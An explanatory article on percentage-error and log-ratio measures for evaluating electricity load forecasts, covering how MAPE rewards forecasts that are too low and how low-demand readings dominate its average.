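# Percentage errors and log-ratio measures for evaluating load forecasts

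## Forecast errors and the need for a relative measure

The mean absolute percentage error (MAPE) measures forecast accuracy by expressing each error as a percentage of the actual value, ignoring the sign, and averaging the percentages. Log-ratio measures have a similar purpose but use the logarithm of the forecast divided by the actual value. Both are relative measures that compare an error with the size of the quantity being forecast, so the score has no unit and stays the same whether the data are in watts or gigawatts. Forecasters in manufacturing, retailing and many other trades rely on them. Most of the examples here come from electricity demand, or load, where forecasters use the same methods for whole countries and single homes.

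### Load forecasts and their scales

A load forecast predicts how much electricity a group of consumers will draw at a future time. Most are point forecasts, which give one number for each hour or half-hour rather than a range. The forecast origin is the time of the last known reading, and the horizon is the length of time from the origin to the predicted value.

Utilities use load forecasts to schedule generation and buy power ahead through forward contracts. Grid operators use them to control load and keep the network within its limits. The subject has grown as electric heating and electric vehicles make demand more volatile and use up spare capacity in local networks, and as smart meters supply detailed readings from individual customers. Hopf, Hartstang and Staake (2023), in *Meta-Regression Analysis of Errors in Short-Term Electricity Load Forecasting*, gathered published results for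 421 forecasting models from 59 studies, all with horizons of up to a week. About three quarters of the models predicted load one day ahead. Of the 421 models, 147 covered a whole power system and 146 a single household or building. Most of the rest covered sums of several meters, and only 23 covered substations.

The literature therefore deals mainly with very large and very small loads. A country the size of Britain draws tens of gigawatts. One of its households averages a few hundred watts, but its load drops below a hundred watts at night and jumps to several kilowatts when somebody cooks or charges a car. The country's average load is roughly a hundred million times the household's.

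### Why errors in megawatts do not average well

Let A stand for the actual value and F for the forecast. The error is F − A, so a positive error is an over-forecast and a negative error an under-forecast. Many statisticians write the error the other way round, as A − F. The textbook chapter *Error measures* notes that practising forecasters are divided on the point too, and it is worth checking the convention before comparing signed errors from two sources. The mean absolute error (MAE) avoids the problem, since it drops the signs and averages what is left:

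MAE = (1/n) · Σ |F − A|

The MAE is in the same units as the data. This is useful for a single series, meaning the readings over time from one meter, feeder (a local distribution line), building or region, because an engineer knows what 80 MW means. It is a drawback when there are two or more series. Suppose a region has a steady load of 4,000 MW and a village feeder has a steady load of 2 MW. One forecasting model has an MAE of 80 MW on the region and 1 MW on the feeder. A second model has a slightly higher MAE on the region and half the MAE on the feeder.

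| | Steady load | MAE, first model | MAE, second model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Region | 4,000 MW | 80 MW | 81 MW |
| Feeder | 2 MW | 1 MW | 0.5 MW |
| Average of the two | | 40.5 MW | 40.75 MW |

The second model looks worse when we compare the averages. The feeder hardly affects them, since even a perfect forecast for it would only lower the first model's average from 40.5 to 40 MW. Squaring the errors does not help. Fildes and Goodwin (2007) warn in *Against your better judgment* that a method's performance on the large-valued series will dominate a squared-error measure such as the root mean squared error. A reader also cannot judge a single MAE without knowing the scale of the demand. With the figures from *Error measures*, an MAE of 15 is excellent if demand averages 2,000 and poor if it averages 30.

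Dividing each error by the actual value seems to solve the problem. The first model is then off by 2% on the region and 50% on the feeder, an average of 26%. The second is off by just over 2% and by 25%, an average of about 13.5%, which reflects its improvement on the feeder. Division also cancels the units. *Short Term Load Forecasts of Low Voltage Demand* (2018), a study of local feeders, gives this as the practical attraction of MAPE, because the MAEs of a large and a small feeder cannot be compared directly, whereas percentages need no further adjustment.

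### The basic measures on three readings

Three readings from a small feeder are enough to work through the definitions. The last column is the log ratio, ln(F/A), multiplied by 100.

| Reading | A (kW) | F (kW) | F − A (kW) | APE | 100 · ln(F/A) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40 | 50 | +10 | 25% | +22.3 |
| 2 | 100 | 80 | −20 | 20% | −22.3 |
| 3 | 200 | 220 | +20 | 10% | +9.5 |

The errors average +3.3 kW, so these forecasts run slightly high overall. This average does not measure accuracy, because over-forecasts and under-forecasts cancel. The MAE is (10 + 20 + 20)/3, or 16.7 kW.

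The root mean squared error (RMSE) squares the errors, averages the squares and takes the square root:

RMSE = √[(1/n) · Σ (F − A)²]

Here the squares are 100, 400 and 400, their mean is 300, and the RMSE is 17.3 kW. The RMSE is never smaller than the MAE, and the gap between them widens when a few errors are much larger than the others. *Error measures* gives an example in which a flat forecast misses ten readings by one unit each. Raising one actual value from 10 to 20 increases the MAE from 1 to 1.8, but it increases the mean squared error from 1 to 9 and therefore the RMSE from 1 to 3.

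The absolute percentage error (APE) of one forecast is 100 · |F − A|/A, and MAPE is its mean over all forecasts:

MAPE = (100/n) · Σ |F − A|/A

The mean APE for the three readings is (25 + 20 + 10)/3, or 18.3%. The second and third forecasts both miss by 20 kW, but the second has twice the APE because the actual value was half as large. In a detailed study of four companies, Fildes and Goodwin found that the software in two of them divided by the forecast instead of the actual value, which lets a forecaster improve the score by inflating the forecast.

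The log ratio, ln(F/A), is the natural logarithm of forecast over actual. It is zero for a perfect forecast, positive for an over-forecast and negative for an under-forecast. Both values must be positive. Multiplying the log ratio by 100 gives the error in log points. For small errors, log points and percentages nearly agree. The third forecast, for example, is too high by 10%, or 9.5 log points. The two measures differ more for larger errors. The first forecast is 5/4 of the actual value and the second is 4/5. Because these fractions are reciprocals, the log ratios are equal in size and opposite in sign, at 22.3 and −22.3 log points, while the APEs are 25% and 20%. The mean absolute log ratio for the three forecasts is 18.1 log points, very close to the MAPE in this example.

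### Mean, median and geometric mean

When the outcome is uncertain, the error measure used to score forecasts also determines what counts as a good forecast. Seeing this requires distinguishing three kinds of average.

Suppose a household's load at seven in the evening, on five similar days, is 0.5, 0.5, 0.5, 2 and 4 kW. Household data are often skewed like this, with mostly low values and a few much higher ones. The mean is 1.5 kW, and the median, or middle value, is 0.5 kW. The geometric mean is the fifth root of the product of the five values, which is 1 kW. Averaging the logarithms of the values and taking the exponential of the result gives the same answer, which is why the geometric mean appears wherever log ratios are used. The geometric mean never exceeds the ordinary mean, and the two are equal only if all the values are the same.

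Now suppose that the sixth day's value is equally likely to be any of the five values, and that we must forecast it with a single number. The optimal forecast under a measure is the number that minimises the measure's expected value, given the distribution of possible outcomes. Each row of the table below shows a candidate forecast, and the two columns give its expected errors.

| Forecast | Expected absolute error (kW) | Expected squared error (kW²) |
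|---|---|---|
| 0.5 kW (median) | 1.0 | 2.9 |
| 1.0 kW (geometric mean) | 1.1 | 2.15 |
| 1.5 kW (mean) | 1.2 | 1.9 |

The median minimizes the average absolute error, and the mean minimizes the average squared error. Gneiting (2010) explains in *Making and Evaluating Point Forecasts* that this is true in general. A forecaster who knew everything about this household would still need to know how the client will score the forecast, and one who guessed wrong would be off by a factor of three. Gneiting concludes that it makes little sense to request "some" forecast and then evaluate it with "some" measure. The client should either disclose the measure beforehand or ask for a specific feature of the distribution, such as its mean.

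### How common MAPE is

In business, MAPE has been the favourite for a long time. Gneiting collected four surveys of forecasters in companies and other organisations, with these shares of respondents for each type of measure:

| Year of survey | Squared error | Absolute error | Absolute percentage error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1982 | 27% | 19% | 9% |
| 1995 | 10% | 25% | 52% |
| 2006 | 6% | 20% | 45% |
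| 2007 | 9% | 36% | 44% |

His guess at the reason is that business forecasts mostly concern demand, sales or costs, none of which can be negative.

The rise between 1982 and 1995 is less dramatic than it looks. The first figure comes from Carbone and Armstrong (1982), in *Evaluation of Extrapolative Forecasting Methods*, who asked people at a conference in Quebec City to write down the criteria that *should* be used to judge forecasting methods. Seven of the 75 practitioners wrote down MAPE, as did 15 of the 70 academics. These were unprompted preferences, and are weak evidence of what the practitioners' employers calculated. Botchkarev (2018), in *Performance Metrics (Error Measures) in Machine Learning Regression, Forecasting and Prognostics*, gives 15% for the same survey, which matches the result for the two groups combined. He advises treating the series as a rough trend because the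 surveys differ in method. In the last survey, Fildes and Goodwin questioned 120 forecasters, 115 of them delegates at practitioner conferences, who are probably keener on measurement than most. Even so, a quarter of them named no error measure.

These figures are now old, and later business surveys have asked different questions. Weller and Crone (2012), in *Supply Chain Forecasting*, asked 200 manufacturers for their forecast error "measured as MAPE". The average answer for single products one month ahead was about 40%, although some respondents apparently gave their accuracy instead of their error. Goodwin, Hoover and colleagues (2023), in *Business forecasting methods*, surveyed 370 managers. More than 90% of the organisations that used systematic forecasting methods at least sometimes said they monitored accuracy, but this figure covers all accuracy measures together. The review *Operational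 Research* (2023) still describes MAPE as very popular in practice.

Hopf and colleagues found that 77.2% of the load forecasting studies in their sample reported MAPE, while 12.7% reported normalised RMSE (RMSE divided by a constant such as the mean load). Percentage errors are much less common in academic forecasting generally. Gneiting counted 32 papers that scored forecasts in the 2008 volume of the *International Journal of Forecasting*, of which only 8 used percentage errors and 21 used squared errors. Load forecasters mostly give practical reasons for using MAPE. *A comparative assessment of deep learning models for day-ahead load forecasting* (2023) adopts it as the main measure, ahead of RMSE, because it is easy to interpret and to compare across models. *Load Forecasting in the Era of Smart Grids* (2025) reports it alongside MAE and RMSE. Some use of MAPE is also habitual. In *Forecast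 Evaluation for Data Scientists*, Hewamalage, Ackermann and Bergmeir (2022) criticise machine-learning papers that treat MAPE as a generic error measure and apply it to series with values between −1 and 1, where it is plainly unsuitable.

The habit also affects comparisons between studies. When Hopf and colleagues wanted to compare results across the literature, they could not use MAE or RMSE, which depend on the size of each load, so they chose MAPE. Any peculiarity of MAPE carries over into such comparisons.

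MAPE has two peculiarities that a replacement might share. First, when demand is uncertain, the forecast with the best expected score tends to be one that is too low. Second, when an analyst averages over many hours or customers, the result depends mostly on the readings with low demand. In the feeder example, the 40 kW reading had the smallest error in kilowatts and the largest in per cent. A different formula may correct one peculiarity and leave the other almost unchanged.

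## Why MAPE favours forecasts that are too low

Forecasters have known since the 1980s that forecasts that are too low tend to get the best MAPE. The usual explanation is that MAPE is asymmetric, meaning that it penalises over-forecasts more than under-forecasts, but this is true only for some ways of comparing the two. Writers have used "asymmetric" to describe different comparisons, and one influential paper got the direction wrong.

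### Three senses of asymmetry

For a fixed actual value, MAPE is symmetric. When demand is 100 kW, forecasts of 90 kW and 110 kW both have an APE of 10%. *On the asymmetry of the symmetric mean absolute percentage error* (Goodwin and Lawton, 1999) made this point in reply to proposals to replace MAPE with a "symmetric" version, which gives those two forecasts different errors. *Reliable Grid Forecasting* (2026) also calls MAPE symmetric in this sense, because an over-forecast of 100 MW gives the same error as an under-forecast of 100 MW.

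The lowest sensible forecast of ordinary demand is zero, which has an APE of 100% whatever the actual value. Forecasts that are too high have no such limit, and a forecast of three times the actual value has an APE of 200%. Armstrong and Collopy (1992), in *Error Measures For Generalizing About Forecasting Methods*, listed this among the disadvantages of MAPE. It is compatible with Goodwin and Lawton's observation, because each kilowatt of error adds the same amount to the APE in either direction, but an over-forecast can be wrong by more kilowatts. The difference matters when errors are naturally ratios, because a forecast of half the actual value has an APE of 50% and a forecast of double the actual value has an APE of 100%.

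Another comparison swaps the forecast and the actual value. In *Errors on percentage errors*, a post on his blog Hyndsight, the statistician Rob Hyndman quotes a 1993 example by Makridakis. If the actual value is 150 and the forecast is 100, the APE is 33%. If the actual value is 100 and the forecast is 150, the APE is 50%. The absolute error is 50 in both cases, but the APE divides it by 150 in the first case and by 100 in the second.

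A forecaster has to choose the forecast F before knowing the actual value A. Suppose the forecast is 100 kW. If demand turns out to be 90 kW, the APE is 11.1%, and if it turns out to be 110 kW, the APE is 9.1%. The forecast misses by 10 kW either way, but MAPE divides each error by the actual value, which is lower when the forecast is too high, so the same miss gives a larger percentage error.

| Comparison | Under-forecast | Over-forecast |
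|---|---|---|
| Actual value fixed at 100, error of 10 | F = 90: 10% | F = 110: 10% |
| Actual value fixed at 100, extreme forecasts | F = 0: 100% (the maximum) | F = 300: 200% (no maximum) |
| Forecast and actual value swapped | A = 150, F = 100: 33% | A = 100, F = 150: 50% |
| Forecast fixed at 100, error of 10 | A = 110: 9.1% | A = 90: 11.1% |

The result in the last row is awkward for a grid operator. *Reliable Grid Forecasting* explains that a utility that forecasts too much load commits more generation than it needs, whereas one that forecasts too little may run short of supply. Yet with a forecast of 1,000 MW, MAPE gives a better score when demand is 100 MW above the forecast than when it is 100 MW below.

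### How the direction came to be misstated

According to Hyndman, Armstrong was the first to describe the asymmetry, writing in 1985 that MAPE has "a bias favoring estimates that are below the actual values". Later authors described it less carefully. Makridakis, for example, wrote that "equal errors above the actual value result in a greater APE" than equal errors below it. When the actual value is fixed, equal errors give equal APEs. The APEs in his example differ only because he changes the actual value from 150 to 100.

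Hyndman and Koehler (2006) stated in *Another look at measures of forecast accuracy* that MAPE puts a heavier penalty on positive errors than on negative ones. They defined the error there as the actual value minus the forecast, so their statement means that MAPE penalises under-forecasts more heavily, which is the opposite of what Armstrong had found. Hyndman corrected the mistake on Hyndsight, where he suggests that he and Koehler were probably thinking of a forecast that is too large as a positive error. More than 3,500 later publications cite the paper, which may be one reason why the mistaken claim still turns up.

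The sentence would have been right if the error had been defined as F − A. A reader who finds "MAPE penalises positive errors more heavily" in a textbook therefore has to look up the author's definition of an error to know whether the claim is correct. The words "over-forecast" and "under-forecast" avoid this ambiguity. Foresight, a journal for forecasting practitioners, returned to the subject in 2025. The editor correctly wrote that MAPE penalises forecasts above the actual value more heavily, and that this may tempt people to forecast low. In the same issue, Hyndman (2025) reviewed the history again in *Errors on Percentage Errors*.

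Hyndman does not think the debate is very useful. He argues in his blog post that whether symmetry matters, and whether to measure errors in percentages or in absolute terms, depends entirely on the problem. This is reasonable for the comparisons in the table, since there is no general reason why a score should stay the same when the forecast and the actual value are swapped. There is a case for MAPE when a 10% error is equally bad at any level of demand, but few users seem to be in that position. Armstrong and Collopy note that percentages have no obvious bearing on decisions. In inventory control, for example, a company loses money on surplus stock and missed sales, and neither loss depends on the percentage error. Whatever one thinks of symmetry, choosing MAPE affects which forecast scores best.

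### The forecast that minimises MAPE

Suppose a feeder will draw either 100 or 200 kW, with equal probability. A forecast of 100 kW has an APE of 0% if the load is low and 50% if it is high, or 25% on average. A forecast of 200 kW has an APE of 100% if the load is low and 0% if it is high, or 50% on average. A forecast of 150 kW, the mean load, averages 37.5%. The lowest forecast therefore has the lowest average APE of the three, even though the two loads are equally likely.

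If the load takes a high value H with probability p and a low value L otherwise, the expected APE (as a fraction) is p · (H − L)/H for a forecast of L and (1 − p) · (H − L)/L for a forecast of H. Forecasting H gives the lower expected APE only if p/(1 − p) exceeds H/L. On this feeder, the high load has to be more than twice as likely as the low load. For a house that draws 5 kW when a car is charging and 0.5 kW otherwise, the high load has to be more than ten times as likely, which means a probability above about 91%. A forecaster who was 90% sure that the car would be charging would still get a lower expected MAPE by forecasting 0.5 kW.

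Kolassa and Martin (2011), in *Percentage Errors Can Ruin Your Day (and Rolling the Dice Shows How)*, illustrate the bias with a fair six-sided die. The rolls stand for demand, and the forecaster has to name the same number every time. The average roll is 3.5. The expected MAPE for several forecasts is as follows:

| Forecast | 1 | 2 | 3 | 3.5 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expected MAPE | 59% | 52% | 61% | 71% | 81% |

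For rolls of a fair die, a forecast of 2 has the lowest MAPE, and even a forecast of 1, the lowest possible roll, does better than the average, 3.5. Most of the error in the higher forecasts comes from rolls of 1. A forecast of 3.5 has an APE of 250% when the die shows 1, but only 42% when it shows 6.

The APE is the absolute error multiplied by 1/A, so MAPE is a mean absolute error in which each outcome has a weight of 1/A. For the die, the weights are 1, 1/2, 1/3, 1/4, 1/5 and 1/6, which add up to 2.45. Raising the forecast from 1 to 2 increases the error for a roll of 1, which has a weight of 1, and reduces it for all the other rolls, which have a combined weight of 1.45, so MAPE falls. Raising it from 2 to 3 increases the error for rolls of 1 and 2, which have a combined weight of 1.5, and reduces it for the rest, which have a combined weight of 0.95, so MAPE rises. The best forecast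 is therefore 2, which is the weighted median, the value with no more than half of the total weight on either side.

The same argument works for a continuous quantity such as load. Let f(y) be the probability density of the possible actual values y. The expected APE of a forecast F is

E[APE] = 100 · ∫ |F − y| · f(y)/y dy

The median minimises an ordinary expected absolute error. Here the density f(y) has been replaced by f(y)/y, so the optimal forecast is the median of the distribution whose density is proportional to f(y)/y. It satisfies

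∫₀^F f(y)/y dy = ∫_F^∞ f(y)/y dy

provided that these integrals are finite. Gneiting calls this value the (−1)-median, because the density is multiplied by y to the power −1. Since 1/y gets smaller as y gets larger, the reweighting always shifts probability towards low values, and the optimum cannot be higher than the ordinary median.

The bias occurs even when the distribution is symmetric, as with the die, though skewness widens the gap between the MAPE optimum and the mean. *Commentary on evaluating hierarchical forecasts* makes the general point that, for a symmetric distribution, the same forecast minimises squared and absolute errors, but a different one minimises MAPE.

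When data are very skewed, the median may also be the minimum, so the best forecast under MAPE cannot be lower than the median. The household with evening loads of 0.5, 0.5, 0.5, 2 and 4 kW has a minimum and median of 0.5 kW, which is also the best forecast under MAPE. Forecasting the mean, 1.5 kW, is much worse, with an expected MAPE of 137.5% compared with 32.5% for a forecast of 0.5 kW.

Models trained on MAPE acquire the same bias. De Myttenaere, Golden and colleagues (2016), in *Mean Absolute Percentage Error for Regression Models*, prove that finding the best model under MAPE is equivalent to weighted regression on absolute errors. According to *Using the Mean Absolute Percentage Error for Regression Models* (2015), any median regression software that accepts a weight for each observation can fit such a model. De Myttenaere and colleagues also prove that, under suitable conditions,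 a model fitted by minimising MAPE approaches the best possible MAPE as the data accumulate. More data will therefore not remove the bias, because the model that minimises MAPE itself forecasts too low.

Analysts who use only MAPE to choose between finished models run a similar risk. *A better measure of relative prediction accuracy for model selection* (Tofallis) finds that MAPE systematically selects models that predict too low. *Model Comparison and Calibration Assessment* (Fissler, Lorentzen and Mayer, 2023) recommends deciding on the target first and then choosing an error measure to match. Under this rule, a forecaster would choose MAPE only if the target were the (−1)-median, and it is hard to think of a scheduling or purchasing decision that calls for that target.

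### How large the bias is

The size of the bias depends on how uncertain the load is. It can be calculated exactly if the load follows a lognormal distribution, a common model for positive quantities with occasional high values. The logarithm of the load is then normally distributed with mean μ and standard deviation σ, and the load itself has median exp(μ) and mean exp(μ + σ²/2).

To find the MAPE optimum, let x = ln y, so that x is normal and the weight 1/y equals exp(−x). Multiplying the normal density by this weight gives an expression proportional to

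exp(−(x − μ)²/(2σ²) − x)

Completing the square in the exponent turns this into

exp(−(x − (μ − σ²))²/(2σ²))

times a constant. The result is another normal density with the same standard deviation, but with its centre lowered from μ to μ − σ². Its median is μ − σ², and converting back from logarithms gives the optimal forecast:

F = exp(μ − σ²)

*Perspectives on Constrained Forecasting* (2020) points out that this is also the mode, or most likely value, of the original lognormal distribution. For other distributions, the two values generally differ.

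The table gives the result for three values of σ. About two thirds of outcomes lie within the stated factor of the median, above or below.

| σ | Two thirds of outcomes within a factor of | MAPE optimum below the median by | MAPE optimum below the mean by | Chance that this forecast is too low |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.03 | 1.03 | 0.09% | 0.13% | 51% |
| 0.3 | 1.35 | 8.6% | 12.6% | 62% |
| 0.7 | 2.0 | 39% | 52% | 76% |

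A σ of 0.03 would suit a large, predictable load, such as that of a whole country a day ahead. The bias is then less than a tenth of one per cent, far too small to matter beside the other errors in the forecast, so people who work only with national demand can use MAPE for years without noticing the bias. A σ of 0.7 would suit an erratic load, such as that of a single home at a busy time of day. The best forecast under MAPE is then less than half the mean, and the actual load exceeds it about three times out of four. The bias grows roughly with the square of σ, so doubling the relative uncertainty makes it about four times as large.

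In *What Is the Best Point Forecast?*, Rostami-Tabar (2026) plots an even more erratic lognormal series, for which the best forecast is about 4.5 under squared error, 2.5 under absolute error and 1 under MAPE. All three forecasts come from the same known distribution, so the differences come from the error measures, not from model quality.

How much does a forecaster gain by going low? For the lognormal, the best attainable MAPE works out at 100 · (2Φ(σ) − 1), where Φ is the cumulative probability of the standard normal distribution. Forecasts of the median and the mean score as follows:

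| σ | Expected MAPE, optimal forecast | Expected MAPE, median | Expected MAPE, mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.03 | 2.4% | 2.4% | 2.4% |
| 0.3 | 23.6% | 24.7% | 26.1% |
| 0.7 | 51.6% | 65.9% | 87.9% |

On the most erratic load, a forecaster who correctly reports the mean gets a MAPE of 88%, while one with the same information who reports less than half the mean gets 52%. A manager comparing the two scores would conclude that the second forecaster was much more skilled.

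*Error measures* warns that a statistically savvy forecaster might respond by cutting every forecast from the company's software by, for example, 10%. SAS's *tumbling dice* (2011), a summary of Kolassa and Martin's article, says the likely result in a business is chronic stock shortages and poor customer service. Whether the cut lowers the MAPE depends on the series. If the software forecasts the mean, a 10% cut lowers the expected MAPE from 26.1% to 23.7% when σ is 0.3, which is close to the lowest achievable. When σ is 0.03, the same cut raises it from 2.4% to 9.9%. The incentive to cut forecasts is therefore strongest for small and irregular loads, where others will also find it hardest to tell deliberate bias from bad luck.

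Squaring the percentage errors, as one squares ordinary errors to obtain the mean, makes the bias worse. Gneiting gives the optimal forecast under squared percentage error as E[1/Y]/E[1/Y²], where Y is the uncertain actual value. For the lognormal this equals exp(μ − 1.5σ²), which is 52% below the median when σ is 0.7, compared with 39% under MAPE. Taking the median of the APEs instead of their mean reduces the bias. Armstrong and Collopy recommend it partly for this reason, although they also found medians too insensitive to be of much use for tuning a model.

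### When a smaller forecast is always better

The formula for the optimum assumes that f(y)/y has a finite integral, which fails if the actual value is close to zero too often. A simulation by Gneiting shows how badly MAPE can perform in that case. He simulates the daily value of a volatile asset, the quantity to be forecast, by squaring a normal variable with mean zero and a variance σₜ² that changes from day to day. The asset value averages 1 over the long run but is only a small fraction of that on many days.

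Three imaginary forecasters each make 100,000 forecasts. The statistician knows the process and the current variance, and always forecasts the true mean for the day. Every day, the optimist forecasts 5 and the pessimist forecasts 0.05. The statistician is clearly the most skilled. The scores below give percentage errors as ratios, so 1 means 100%.

| Forecaster | Mean squared error | Mean absolute error | Mean error divided by actual | Mean error divided by forecast |
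|---|---|---|---|---|
| Statistician | 5.07 | 0.97 | 258,000 | 0.97 |
| Optimist | 22.73 | 4.35 | 1,396,000 | 0.87 |
| Pessimist | 7.61 | 0.96 | 14,000 | 19.24 |

The statistician ranks first only on squared error. The pessimist does very slightly better on absolute error because the statistician forecasts the mean, while the forecast that minimises expected absolute error is the median, which here is 0.455 times the mean. Gneiting also adds a fourth forecaster, "Mr. Bayes", who knows the measure in advance and tailors the forecast to it. His mean absolute error is 0.86, which is lower than the pessimist's.

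Under MAPE, the pessimist's score is about 18 times better than the statistician's because a few days when the asset value is almost zero dominate the average. On such a day, the error is practically equal to the forecast, so the APE is practically F/A. This makes the whole score almost proportional to the forecast. The optimist's forecast is 100 times the pessimist's, and so is the optimist's score, apart from rounding. Anyone in this game can roughly halve their MAPE by halving all their forecasts, and halving them again has roughly the same effect.

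The process stops only when the forecast is about as small as the smallest value in the data. The (−1)-median does not exist here because the density f(y)/y has infinite weight next to zero, so no point can divide it into equal halves. Mr. Bayes therefore forecasts 0.0000000001 every day and scores 1.00, or 100%, as a forecast of practically zero does on any series. His forecast is useless, yet the statistician's score is 258,000 times as high, which MAPE counts as worse.

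A country's electricity demand never behaves like this, because its minimum is high. Even the lognormal density falls fast enough near zero for a proper optimum to exist. The simulation more closely resembles a small customer whose meter often reads close to zero. For such a customer, a MAPE in the thousands of per cent reflects the lowest readings more than the quality of the forecasts.

### Dividing by the forecast

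Dividing the error by the forecast instead of the actual value favours forecasts that are too high, the opposite of MAPE's bias. *Error measures* notes that some forecasters prefer this variant, and mentions the practical advantage that forecasts are less likely to be zero. It describes the variant's properties as otherwise similar to MAPE's, which is not true of the direction of the bias.

The measure is |F − A|/F, or |1 − A/F|. The error of an over-forecast is now at most 100%, while the error of an under-forecast has no upper limit. The optimal forecast balances the outcomes below and above it, weighting each by y instead of 1/y, so it is the median of the density proportional to y · f(y). For a lognormal load this is exp(μ + σ²), which is above both the load's median and its mean. It is 9.4% above the load's median when σ is 0.3 and 63% above when σ is 0.7.

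Gneiting's simulation shows the same reversal. The optimist scores 0.87 and beats the statistician, while the pessimist comes last with 19.24. Mr. Bayes forecasts 2.366 times the true mean and scores 0.75.

Kolassa and Martin tried further variants on the die. One caps each APE at 100%, and another divides the error by the larger of the forecast and the actual value. Working through the six outcomes gives these optimal forecasts:

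| Measure | Best forecast for a fair die | Expected score |
|---|---|---|
| Error divided by actual (MAPE) | 2 | 52% |
| The same, capped at 100% per forecast | 3 | 44% |
| Error divided by the larger of the two | 4 | 34% |
| Error divided by forecast | 5 | 37% |

The cap removes much of the bias because a roll of 1 can no longer produce an APE of 200% or more. But it also gives the same score to every forecast of at least double the actual value, so a forecaster who will overshoot by that much anyway has no reason to reduce the error.

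## How low demand dominates an average of percentage errors

MAPE weights each absolute error by 1/A, where A is the actual demand, so quiet hours and small customers influence the average by more than their share of the electricity, whether the forecasts are too high or too low. This happens even when all actual values are positive. Zero readings are a separate problem because the APE is undefined for them.

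### Quiet hours and busy hours

An error of 100 MW has an APE of 1% when demand is 10,000 MW and 2% when demand is 5,000 MW. Suppose a region draws 10,000 MW for twelve hours and 5,000 MW for the other twelve, and the forecast misses by 100 MW every hour. The MAPE is 1.5%, and the low-demand hours account for two thirds of it, although they use only a third of the energy. A forecaster with time to improve only half the day would lower the MAPE twice as much by making the same reduction in MW error in the low-demand hours, even though errors at peak usually cost more.

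The size of the errors also affects how much the quiet hours dominate. If the forecast missed by only 50 MW in those hours, the APE would be 1% all day and the two halves of the day would contribute equally. Large systems probably fall between these cases, because their demand is steadier at night. According to *Factors Affecting Load Forecast Accuracy* (2017), errors are typically smaller in sleeping hours than in the daytime. *Extending Load Forecasting from Zonal Aggregates to Individual Nodes* (2025) likewise reports that the errors of all its models grew with the forecast horizon, then fell slightly late in the day.

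Some researchers have measured the effect on local networks. Chattopadhyay, Oelhaf and colleagues (2026), in *Peak-Aware Short-Term Load Forecasting Across Distribution Grid Aggregation Levels*, made day-ahead forecasts over a year for 115 Swiss postcode areas, 387 British substations and 485 low-voltage feeders. They took the 99th percentile of the previous 14 days as each series' recent peak level, and counted a reading as high demand if it reached 80% of that level. They also divided the absolute errors by the peak level to obtain a normalised MAE. Their results for Chronos-2, a general-purpose forecasting model pretrained on many kinds of time series, were as follows:

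| | Normalised MAE, high demand | Normalised MAE, other readings | MAPE, high demand | MAPE, other readings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Postcode areas | 0.039 | 0.043 | 4.5% | 8.3% |
| Substations | 0.080 | 0.073 | 9.5% | 16.6% |
| Feeders | 0.138 | 0.091 | 16.1% | 23.4% |

The average absolute error on the feeders was about 50% larger at high demand than at other times, but the MAPE was lower. An engineer who saw only the MAPE figures would conclude that the model was most accurate at high demand.

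The weighting can also change which model scores best. At the substations, Chronos-2 and a simple average of the previous seven days had the same normalised MAE, 0.074. The simple average was much worse at high demand (0.117 against 0.080) and slightly better the rest of the time (0.068 against 0.073). Its MAPE was lower, at 15.0% against 15.8%. Part of this lead arises because Chattopadhyay and colleagues set Chronos-2 to forecast the 70th percentile of substation demand, and MAPE penalises forecasts that run high.

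*Evaluating Supervised Machine Learning Models* (Liu, Cabrera Martin and colleagues, 2026) provides weaker evidence that low readings inflate MAPE. Liu and colleagues used two public datasets from the UCI Machine Learning Repository. *Seoul Bike Sharing Demand* (2020) counts the public bicycles rented in Seoul each hour, and *Individual Household Electric Power Consumption* contains almost four years of one-minute readings from a house near Paris. The bicycle data gave an MAE of 14.57 bicycles and a MAPE of 16.62%, while the power data gave 0.0216 kW and 3.49%. Liu and colleagues conclude that low-demand intervals dominate the bicycle MAPE, since a miss of 14 bicycles is only a small percentage error in a busy hour.

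That may well be true, but these averages do not establish it. A city that rented exactly 88 bicycles every hour, with a forecast that always missed by 14.57, would have practically the same MAE and MAPE but no quiet hours. So would a house with a constant load of 0.62 kW and a constant error of 0.0216 kW. Knowing the average demand would help. If Seoul rented several hundred bicycles in an average hour, the errors would add up to only a few per cent of all rentals, and a MAPE of 16.62% would have to come largely from the quiet hours. A split by demand level, like the one for the feeders, would show directly how much the quiet hours contribute. Liu and colleagues plot percentage errors rising steeply near zero, which confirms that single readings can have very large APEs but does not show how much they contribute to the average.

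### A factory and a workshop

Differences between customers are usually much larger than differences between hours. Suppose a supplier has two customers. A factory draws 1,000 kW against a forecast of 1,050 kW, an APE of 5%. A workshop draws 2 kW against a forecast of 3 kW, an APE of 50%. The MAPE is 27.5%. The supplier can afford to improve one of the two forecasts:

| | Factory's APE | Workshop's APE | MAPE | Total absolute error |
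|---|---|---|---|---|
| Current forecasts | 5% | 50% | 27.5% | 51 kW |
| Workshop's error halved | 5% | 25% | 15% | 50.5 kW |
| Factory's forecast perfect | 0% | 50% | 25% | 1 kW |

Halving the workshop's error removes 0.5 kW of error and lowers the MAPE by 12.5 points, while a perfect forecast for the factory removes 50 kW and lowers it by only 2.5 points. Each kilowatt of error at the workshop adds 500 times as much to the MAPE as a kilowatt at the factory, because the factory's load is 500 times as large. WAPE, which divides total absolute error by total demand, would fall from 5.1% to 0.1% with the perfect factory forecast.

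The imbalance grows with the number of small customers. With nine such workshops and one factory, the factory would use 98% of the electricity but have a tenth of the weight in the MAPE. Most real portfolios have a few large customers and many small ones.

### Why small loads have larger percentage errors

The workshop in this example has both a small load and a percentage error ten times larger. This is realistic, because small loads are harder to predict in relative terms, even for a forecaster who makes no mistakes.

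Counts of independent events, such as purchases of one product in a shop, show this most simply. They often follow a Poisson distribution, whose variance equals its mean. The standard deviation is then the square root of the mean, and the relative spread (standard deviation divided by mean) is

√m / m = 1/√m

For a mean of 4 the relative spread is 50%, and for a mean of 400 it is 5%. A forecaster who knows both means exactly still has percentage errors about ten times as large on the smaller count. *Mean Absolute Percentage Error (MAPE) Has Served Its Duty*, a post by Blue Yonder, which sells forecasting software to retailers, gives the MAPE of a perfect forecast as 31% for a product that sells 10 a day and 8% for one that sells 100. The average over the two products is almost 20%, and the slower product contributes four fifths of it. The forecaster could lower that average only by biasing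 the forecasts downwards.

Adding up customers smooths electricity load in a similar way, although load is not a count. If n similar customers vary independently, their total load grows in proportion to n but its standard deviation grows only in proportion to √n, so the relative spread falls as 1/√n. In percentage terms, the total load of 100 such homes should be ten times as predictable as the load of one.

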